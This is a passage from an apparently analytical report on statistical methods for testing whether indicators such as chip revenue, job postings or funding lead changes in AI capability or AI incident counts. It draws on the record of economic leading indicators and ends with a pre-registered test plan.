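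The closest public series to a count of near misses comes from the OECD monitor, which counts hazards separately from incidents. The hazard count has all the defects the monitor has as a target series, and some of the hazards are only opinions, not near misses. Because the same news articles and language models produce both counts, a burst of press attention would raise them together. If the OECD changed its instructions so that the models classed more events as incidents, the hazard count would fall and the incident count would rise on the same day, even if actual events had not changed.

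Confidential reports from AI companies could avoid some of these problems, particularly if companies had to record every near miss of a defined type. The reports would also need to include the number of tasks the systems performed, as a measure of use.

A direct candidate for capability is the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, since progress may speed up as AI does more of the work. But a company has to decide what counts as doing the work, and a looser definition would raise the share even if the AI systems' work stayed the same. For example, an AI system might write all the code for an experiment that a person designed, or design an experiment that a person later rejects.

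AI's share of research is also unusual among the candidates because it can rise as a result of capability gains. A better model can take over more research, so it raises both the indicator and the capability index. To show that the indicator leads, an analyst would have to find that changes in it come before changes in capability growth, after allowing for the model release that caused both. That would take data from several model generations, all measured in the same way.

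### When the target moves the indicator

The same loop exists for chips. NVIDIA told investors in August 2026 that more computing power gives AI companies more intelligence, users and revenue, which in turn pay for more computing power. Better AI systems therefore lead to chip orders as well as result from them.

The record from 2023 fits this description. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the same quarter that NVIDIA's data-centre revenue fell to its low of $3.62 billion. By May 2023, NVIDIA was increasing supply "to meet surging demand", and in the quarter to July its data-centre revenue was $10.3 billion, almost three times the low. The release was very probably a major cause of the increase. An analyst who looked only for cases where chip sales came first would miss this effect.

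Investment can also drive both compute orders and job postings. NVIDIA estimates that venture capital investment in AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that recipients spend roughly 70 per cent of such funding on computing. The rest can pay for staff. A rise in investment could therefore increase chip orders first and job postings later, or the reverse, depending on which takes longer to arrange. NVIDIA has itself invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies, so some of its customers' orders depend on its willingness to finance them.

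A striking model release can raise both indicators and incident counts. Suppose investors respond to a release by funding more hiring, and job postings rise two months later. People also start using the model, journalists look for problems, and incident reports rise five months after the release. Postings then lead incidents by three months after each such release, although stopping the hiring would not prevent any incidents.

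A simple precaution is to test both directions. In the 120-month example with a six-month window, suppose five of the six target turns follow an indicator turn. The p-value is 0.019, as before. The analyst then counts how many of the eight indicator turns follow a target turn. Each has a 26.5 per cent chance of doing so by luck. If two do, which is about what chance would produce, the evidence supports only the indicator leading the target. If six do, the p-value for the reverse direction is 0.006, and the indicator appears to follow the target at least as reliably as it leads it.

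This differs from the trigger rate, which looks for target turns *after* indicator turns. Testing both directions cannot reveal a common cause whose effects always arrive in the same order. In the model release example, postings always turn before incidents, so the reverse test would show nothing unusual.

### Removing a third series

*Partial event coincidence analysis* tries to remove the influence of a third series. *Partial event coincidence analysis for distinguishing direct and indirect coupling* (Lu, Donner and colleagues, 2022) adapted it from methods for continuous signals. It works as follows for job postings (series 1), incidents (series 2) and major model releases (series 3).

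1. For each pair of series, calculate the share of events in one that an event in the other follows within the coincidence window.
2. Swap the two series, calculate the share again, and take the average. Call the result Q₁₂ for postings and incidents, Q₁₃ for postings and releases, and Q₂₃ for incidents and releases.
3. Put these values in a square table with ones on the diagonal, and invert it as a matrix.
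4. Divide each off-diagonal entry of the inverse by the square root of the product of the two matching diagonal entries, and ignore its sign.

For three series, the last two steps reduce to

partial Q₁₂ = |Q₁₂ − Q₁₃Q₂₃| / √[(1 − Q₁₃²)(1 − Q₂₃²)].

Suppose Q₁₃ is 0.8 and Q₂₃ is 0.7, so their product is 0.56. If Q₁₂ is also 0.56, the partial value is zero, and the model releases can account for the whole match between postings and incidents. If Q₁₂ is 0.7, the partial value is 0.33, and the releases can account for only part of the match.

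A partial value above zero is not enough to show a direct link, because unrelated events also coincide by chance. In the running example, the two shares for an unrelated pair would average about 0.30. If all three pairs had that value, the formula would give a partial value of 0.23 even though the series were unrelated. The analyst needs surrogate series to judge what counts as high. Lu and colleagues used 1,000 surrogates for each series and treated a value as significant if it exceeded 99 per cent of the surrogate results.

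The test used simulated oscillators whose true links were known. In one case, a central oscillator influenced four others that had no direct links with one another. Once that influence was strong enough, the ordinary coincidence measure showed false links among all four. The partial measure removed all the false links and kept the real links to the centre. These results are averages over 100 simulations, and individual results varied considerably.

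One of the researchers' other tests used about 1,000 events in each series, far more than an analyst of AI data would have. In their simplest case, they could recognise an indirect link after only five or six cycles, but that result was also an average over 100 simulated records, and an analyst of AI has only one historical record.

The method also gives the same result whether postings come before incidents or after them, because Step 2 averages the two orders of events. Lu and colleagues leave a directional version to future work. An analyst would therefore need to test the lead separately, and would still not know whether the part that remained after removing releases was the part that came first.

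The surrogates are artificial job-postings series with no link to incidents or model releases, so comparing the real postings with them can't rule out the possibility that releases affect both postings and incidents. A better comparison would use artificial postings that respond to releases as often as the real ones do but have no direct link to incidents.

Companies release models so often that almost every turn in job postings will come shortly after a release. An analyst who chose which releases to count after seeing the postings and incidents could explain away almost any match between them. She would therefore have to define a major release in advance, for example as one that raises the best capability score by at least a fixed amount. She also cannot control for a cause she has not measured, such as a private funding agreement.

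A simpler check is to exclude the indicator turns that came soon after a major release. If five of eight turns in job postings did, three remain. With the same six-month window, each of the three has a 26.5 per cent probability of being followed by a target turn by chance. If all three are followed by one, the p-value is 0.019, and if only two are, it is 0.17.

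## Choosing among many indicators and judging them in real time

A test needs a minimum number of target turning points, and that number rises with every other indicator the analyst has tried.

### How many turning points a test needs

With N target turns, the lead profile cannot give a p-value below 1/2^N, so it needs at least five turns for a result at the 5 per cent level. This is a one-sided test, which looks only for a lead. An analyst who would also report a lag has to double the p-value, and so needs at least six turns.

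The coincidence test can work with fewer target peaks if the indicator rarely turns. Suppose the record covers 32 quarters, the window is four quarters and the indicator has three peaks. The chance of a lucky hit at each target peak is then 1 − (1 − 4/32)³ = 0.33.

| Target peaks | Hits | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.044 |

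Three target peaks are enough if the indicator precedes all of them. If it misses one, the analyst needs five. The table assumes that peaks are independent, so regular spacing in both series would make the true p-values higher.

### What a failed test leaves open

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the indicator has no lead. Suppose an indicator precedes 80 per cent of target peaks within the window. With three target peaks, it has a 0.8³ = 51 per cent chance of preceding them all, so the test would miss it about half the time. With two target peaks, even a perfect record could not pass, so a failure is uninformative.

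A confidence interval for the true hit rate is useful alongside the p-value. If the indicator precedes one target peak out of three, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1 to 91 per cent, which includes both the 33 per cent expected from luck and the 80 per cent expected from a good indicator.

To argue that an indicator is useless, the analyst should choose the lowest hit rate that would be useful and check whether the data rule it out. No hits in three turning points would be fairly strong evidence against a true hit rate of 80 per cent, because an indicator with that rate would miss all three only 0.8 per cent of the time.

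### Searching through many indicators

If an analyst tests 20 useless, independent indicators at the 5 per cent level, one will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If she also tries every combination of three windows, two lags and two dating rules, she tests each indicator 12 times, and the average number of false successes rises from 1 to 12. Many of these will be the same lucky match found under slightly different settings, so the chance of at least one false success is hard to calculate, but it is higher than 64 per cent.

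The early economic indicators came from a search like this. Mitchell and Burns examined about 500 series, kept 71, and then picked the 21 they considered most trustworthy (Moore, 1961, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions*). Many of the series covered only five revivals. If all 500 had covered five revivals and each had an even chance of leading any given revival, about 16 would have led all five by chance.

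The simplest remedy is to choose one indicator, window, lag and dating rule before looking at the data. The analyst can still explore other versions afterwards, as long as she treats what she finds as ideas to test on new turning points.

An analyst who tests several indicators can divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. With 20 tests, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. To meet that threshold, the lead profile needs nine target turns, all led by the indicator, and the 32-quarter coincidence test needs six hits out of six. In a series that turned as often as Connecticut's employment, nine turns would take about 30 years.

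The correction is too strict when indicators resemble one another, as NVIDIA's revenue and TSMC's do, because 20 similar indicators offer fewer than 20 separate chances of a lucky result. Simulating the whole search accounts for this similarity.

1. Keep the real target and make surrogate versions of all 20 indicators. Make the same random changes to each, so that the surrogates resemble one another as much as the real indicators do.
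2. Run the full search on the surrogates, with every window, lag and dating rule, and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count the simulated searches whose smallest p-value was at least as low as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

For example, the best real indicator might have a p-value of 0.004. If 60 of the 999 simulated searches do at least as well, the corrected p-value is 0.061. The simulation must include everything the analyst tried, even an indicator she dropped after a glance at its chart, so she needs a written record of every choice.

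### How economic indicators did on later data

Waiting for new turning points is a stronger check. Mitchell and Burns chose their 21 series using records that ended with the revival of 1933, so the next peak and trough were a fair test of those series. The table uses Moore's counts.

| Turning points | Series that led | Coincided | Lagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier troughs, on average | 19 | 0 | 2 |
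| June 1938 trough | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Earlier peaks, on average | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| May 1937 peak | 12 | 3 | 6 |

Mitchell and Burns had chosen the series for their behaviour at troughs, and the number of leads fell at the new trough but hardly changed at the new peak. Selection would produce this pattern, because some of the chosen series had led earlier troughs by chance. The evidence is weak, though, because a series that leads on average still lags sometimes, so some decline was likely anyway. All 21 series also went through the same recession, so their results are far from independent.

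Every series had a peak and a trough matching the economy's, but eight also had an extra contraction in 1933–35. Moore writes that the charts contained many little puzzles that must have troubled people reading them at the time.

Hymans examined what such a reader would have predicted from the composite leading index. During an upswing, the reader would predict a peak after two monthly falls in a row and cancel the prediction after two rises in a row. The rule for troughs was the reverse. A peak prediction counted as correct from three months before the peak to two months after, or from up to nine months before if it then continued without a break through the peak.

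Between 1948 and 1971, the rule signaled a peak in 57 months, and 28 of those signals were false. Hymans concluded that one might as well flip a coin when the CLI signals a peak. Counting all types of prediction, the rule was wrong in 50 of 285 months, whereas always predicting no change would have been wrong in 64.

None of the 25 trough predictions was false. But contractions lasted only about a year, and a prediction could count as correct if it came up to six months before the trough, so even a careless one had a good chance of being right.

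Hymans's rule also gave shorter leads, by about three months at seven of the ten turns in the official record. The index missed the 1957 peak entirely under his rule, although its official lead there was eight months.

Some economists defended the index by arguing that its false signals came before slowdowns. Hymans checked eight of these signals and found that the argument could justify only one, from April 1951. The economist Ilse Mintz had reached the opposite conclusion, and Hymans attributed the difference to hindsight. She could ignore brief reversals in the index that would have cancelled the signal for a reader at the time.

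More elaborate methods have also had trouble with new data. In the 1980s, James Stock and Mark Watson built a recession index after searching hundreds, if not thousands, of possible models. Filardo reports in *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?* that the index gave no advance warning of the 1990 recession, the first after it was built. He also warns that a search through many useless variables will probably turn up some that seem to explain the past.

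Marcellino (2005), in *Leading Indicators*, adds that the index did poorly again in the next recession. He gives a different reason, that the financial series that had led well in the 1980s were not particularly useful in the next two recessions. Two recessions are too few to distinguish a real change in the economy from a lucky choice of variables.

### Using the figures available at the time

A real-time test uses *vintage data*, the figures as they stood on each past date. Later versions contain corrections that nobody could have used at the time. Later versions of an index can also have different components, chosen because the old ones missed a recession. Marcellino notes that past performance often drove revisions to the leading index, though much less so from the 1990s.

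Filardo collected 256 monthly editions of the index, from 1977 to 1998, and applied the same rules to each. For the 1990 recession, a rule that required three monthly falls in a row gave a signal from three months late to 12 months early, depending on the edition. Revisions often removed false signals. Models that relied mainly on interest rates and share prices were less affected, because those figures are not revised.

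Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, ran a similar test on forecasts of industrial production. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, the leading index predicted production with revised data but not in real time. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) later found that it could forecast production growth in real time. For a broader index of economic activity, however, the leading indicators did not do significantly better than simple forecasts based on that series' own past.

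Early figures did slightly better than revised ones in Hymans's test, although he had expected them to do worse. From 1956 to 1971, 41 per cent of peak predictions were false with early figures and 50 per cent with revised ones. Each version produced 13 false predictions, but the early figures produced six more correct ones, mostly because they gave a longer lead at the 1969 peak.

His rule used only the direction of each change, and the early figures had the wrong direction in only 16 of 190 months. He also kept the list of ingredients fixed, while Filardo's list changed between some editions. Those changes to the list may explain much of the difference between the two results.

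In a test on AI data, the analyst should date the indicator's turns from the figures available at the time and the target's turns from the best later figures, because she wants to predict what really happened. This requires saved copies of both series. For example, METR's correction of its time horizons could change a model's place in the series long after a warning was due.

### Turning an indicator into a warning

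Neftçi's *sequential probability method* (1982) gives a running probability that the indicator has passed a peak, and the analyst issues a warning when that probability is high enough. Filardo has a version of this method.

1. Divide the indicator's past growth figures into expansions and contractions, and fit a bell curve to each group.
2. Choose π, the chance that an expansion ends in any given month. Filardo uses 0.02, which implies expansions of about 50 months on average.
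3. Each month, start from last month's probability, P, and allow for the chance that the peak has only just come: a = P + π(1 − P).
4. Find the heights of the two bell curves at the new growth figure, F_c for contractions and F_e for expansions. The new probability is aF_c / [aF_c + (1 − a)F_e].
5. Issue a warning when the probability passes 95 per cent, then start again from zero when it is time to look for the next peak. Filardo restarts 18 months after a recession ends, or a year after a false signal.

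Suppose growth averages 1 per cent a month in expansions and −1 per cent in contractions, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both. The starting probability is zero.

| Month | Growth | Times as likely in a contraction | Probability of a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | 7.4 | 13% |
| 2 | −1.0% | 7.4 | 56% |
| 3 | +0.5% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 4 | −1.0% | 7.4 | 79% |
| 5 | −1.0% | 7.4 | 97% |

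The warning comes in month 5. A rule that required two falls in a row would have given a warning in month 2, and one that required three would have given no warning. The method lowers the probability after the rise in month 3 but keeps part of the earlier evidence.

Unlike Hamilton's regime-switching model, Neftçi's method doesn't allow for a return to expansion during the search. It also treats each month's figure as new evidence, but Filardo uses three-month averages, and neighbouring averages share two months of data, so his probabilities probably rise too fast.

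Filardo used revised data to compare the method with simpler rules on the six US recessions from 1960 to 1990. Two of the rules also required the falls to reach a minimum size.

| Rule | Recessions signalled in advance | Average lead (months) | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row | 6 of 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Two falls of a minimum size | 5 of 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Three falls in a row | 5 of 6 | 7 | 4 |
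| Three falls of a minimum size | 5 of 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Neftçi's method | 6 of 6 | 8 | 4 |

Filardo discounts three of the method's four false signals as weak and short-lived. That is reasonable in hindsight, but someone who received one of these signals at the time would not have known that it would soon fade.

Artis, Bladen-Hovell and Zhang (1996), in *Turning Points in the International Business Cycle*, applied the method to seven large economies. They found no errors at 13 US turning points, but two errors in five peaks for each of Germany, France and the UK.

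The US record is less impressive than it looks, because a signal counted as false only if no turn followed within 24 months. Three of the six US upturns in the test were shorter than that, so a peak signal at any point in them would have counted as correct. Artis and colleagues also used the latest data rather than the figures available at the time.

They point out that long leads and false signals both damage a forecaster's credibility. In 1991, the method signalled that downturns in France and Italy were ending. Both signals lasted more than a year and then disappeared in 1992, and Italy's trough didn't come until November 1993.

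### Scoring the warnings

Because the method gives a probability every month, the analyst can score all of them, including those in months without a warning. Diebold and Rudebusch (1989), in *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, applied formal scoring rules to probabilities calculated from the leading index in this way. Marcellino describes one of these, the *quadratic probability score*, as now in common use:

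score = (2/T) × the sum of (P_t − R_t)².

Here T is the number of months and P_t is the probability given in month t. R_t is 1 if a target turn follows within the window and 0 otherwise. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for the worst possible one.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 months are followed by a turning point in the target series within five months. An indicator gives warnings in 16 of the 100 months, and eight of those warnings are correct.

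| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% every month | 0.200 |
| 10% every month | 0.180 |
| 50% during warnings, 0% otherwise | 0.120 |
| 95% during warnings, 0% otherwise | 0.185 |

The last two forecasts use the same warnings, only half of which are correct. Assigning those warnings a probability of 95 per cent makes the forecast worse than one that gives the average rate of 10 per cent every month. Any indicator should have to beat that constant forecast.

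The analyst also has to choose the threshold for a warning. She can compare thresholds with a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. For both rates, she counts months instead of turning points. The hit rate is the share of months before a target turn that carry a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other months that carry one.

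| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 90 |
| 50% | 8 of 10 | 8 of 90 |
| 20% | 9 of 10 | 31 of 90 |

If an indicator were unrelated to turns, the two rates would be about equal at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen month before a turn has a higher probability than a randomly chosen ordinary month. It is 0.5 for an unrelated indicator and 1 for a perfect one.

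The ROC curve can make an indicator of rare events look better than it is. At the 50 per cent threshold, the false-alarm rate is only 9 per cent, but half the warnings are wrong because ordinary months are nine times as common as months before a turn. The monthly counts also overstate the sample size, because with a five-month window the 10 months before a turn come from only two target turns.

### When a lead is not worth acting on

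Even a real lead may not help anyone make a better decision. Suppose a company tracks an indicator over 20 half-years. The indicator gives a warning at the start of eight of them, and incidents rise in five of those eight. Incidents also rise in one of the 12 half-years without a warning. If warnings and rises were unrelated, at least five of the six rises would fall in the warned half-years only 1.8 per cent of the time, so the lead is statistically significant.

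The company can take a precaution that costs $1 million per half-year and prevents a fixed amount of damage if a rise occurs. The table shows the total gain or loss over ten years, compared with doing nothing.

| Damage prevented per rise | Act only on warnings | Act in every half-year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | −$0.5 million | −$11 million |
| $5 million | $17 million | $10 million |
| $15 million | $67 million | $70 million |

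The indicator helps only when the precaution prevents between $1.6 million and $12 million of damage. The company should never use the precaution if it prevents $1.5 million, and should always use it if it prevents $15 million. The p-value is 1.8 per cent in every row.

A statistically significant lead can also be too short to be useful. If the precaution takes nine months to set up and the warning comes four months before the turning point, the company will be too late, however reliable the warning is.

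### A test plan for one AI indicator

The plan below tests whether growth in the stock of AI chips speeds up before growth in AI capability does. Analysts have already looked at the past record of both series, so only new turning points count.

| Choice | Fixed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Candidate indicator | NVIDIA's data-centre revenue over the last four quarters, divided by its revenue over the 16 quarters before those |
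| Target series | Points gained by the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index over the same four quarters |
| Turning points | Troughs only, since accelerations are the main concern |
| Dating rule | Window rule with k = 2, phases of at least two quarters and cycles of at least five |
| Record | 32 of NVIDIA's fiscal quarters, from February 2027 to January 2035 |
| Lag and window | A hit is an indicator trough three to six quarters before a target trough |
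| Null hypothesis | 999 surrogates of NVIDIA's quarterly revenue growth, converted back to revenue and put through every step above |
| Pass mark | p-value below 0.05 on this one test |
| Vintages | Indicator dated from tables saved on publication; target dated from the edition available in January 2036 |
| Reverse check | The same test with the two series swapped, reported whatever the result |
| Real-time score | Quadratic score of a probability written down each quarter, compared with a constant forecast |
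| Use | The decision the warning would inform, the cost of acting and the damage it would prevent |

The first row measures roughly how fast the stock of chips is growing, though price changes will distort it. Because revenue records deliveries, not orders, the lead only has to cover the roughly eight months assumed earlier for installation, training and testing. A window starting at three quarters is therefore reasonable, and it also leaves time to confirm the indicator's trough, which takes two quarters under the dating rule.

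The coincidence formula gives a rough estimate of how many hits the plan would need. If the indicator has three troughs, each target trough has a 35 per cent chance of being hit by chance, and three hits out of three give a p-value of 0.043. If the indicator has four troughs, three out of three give 0.083, and the analyst would need four out of four. The surrogates will give somewhat different figures because they allow for the spacing between turns.

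If the target has only two troughs by January 2035, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.12 with three indicator troughs, and the analyst should report that the test was inconclusive. So few troughs could easily occur, since the index has had only one plausible acceleration since early 2023. She could instead commit to continuing until the third target trough, but she has to decide now. If she checks the p-value every quarter and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false positive.
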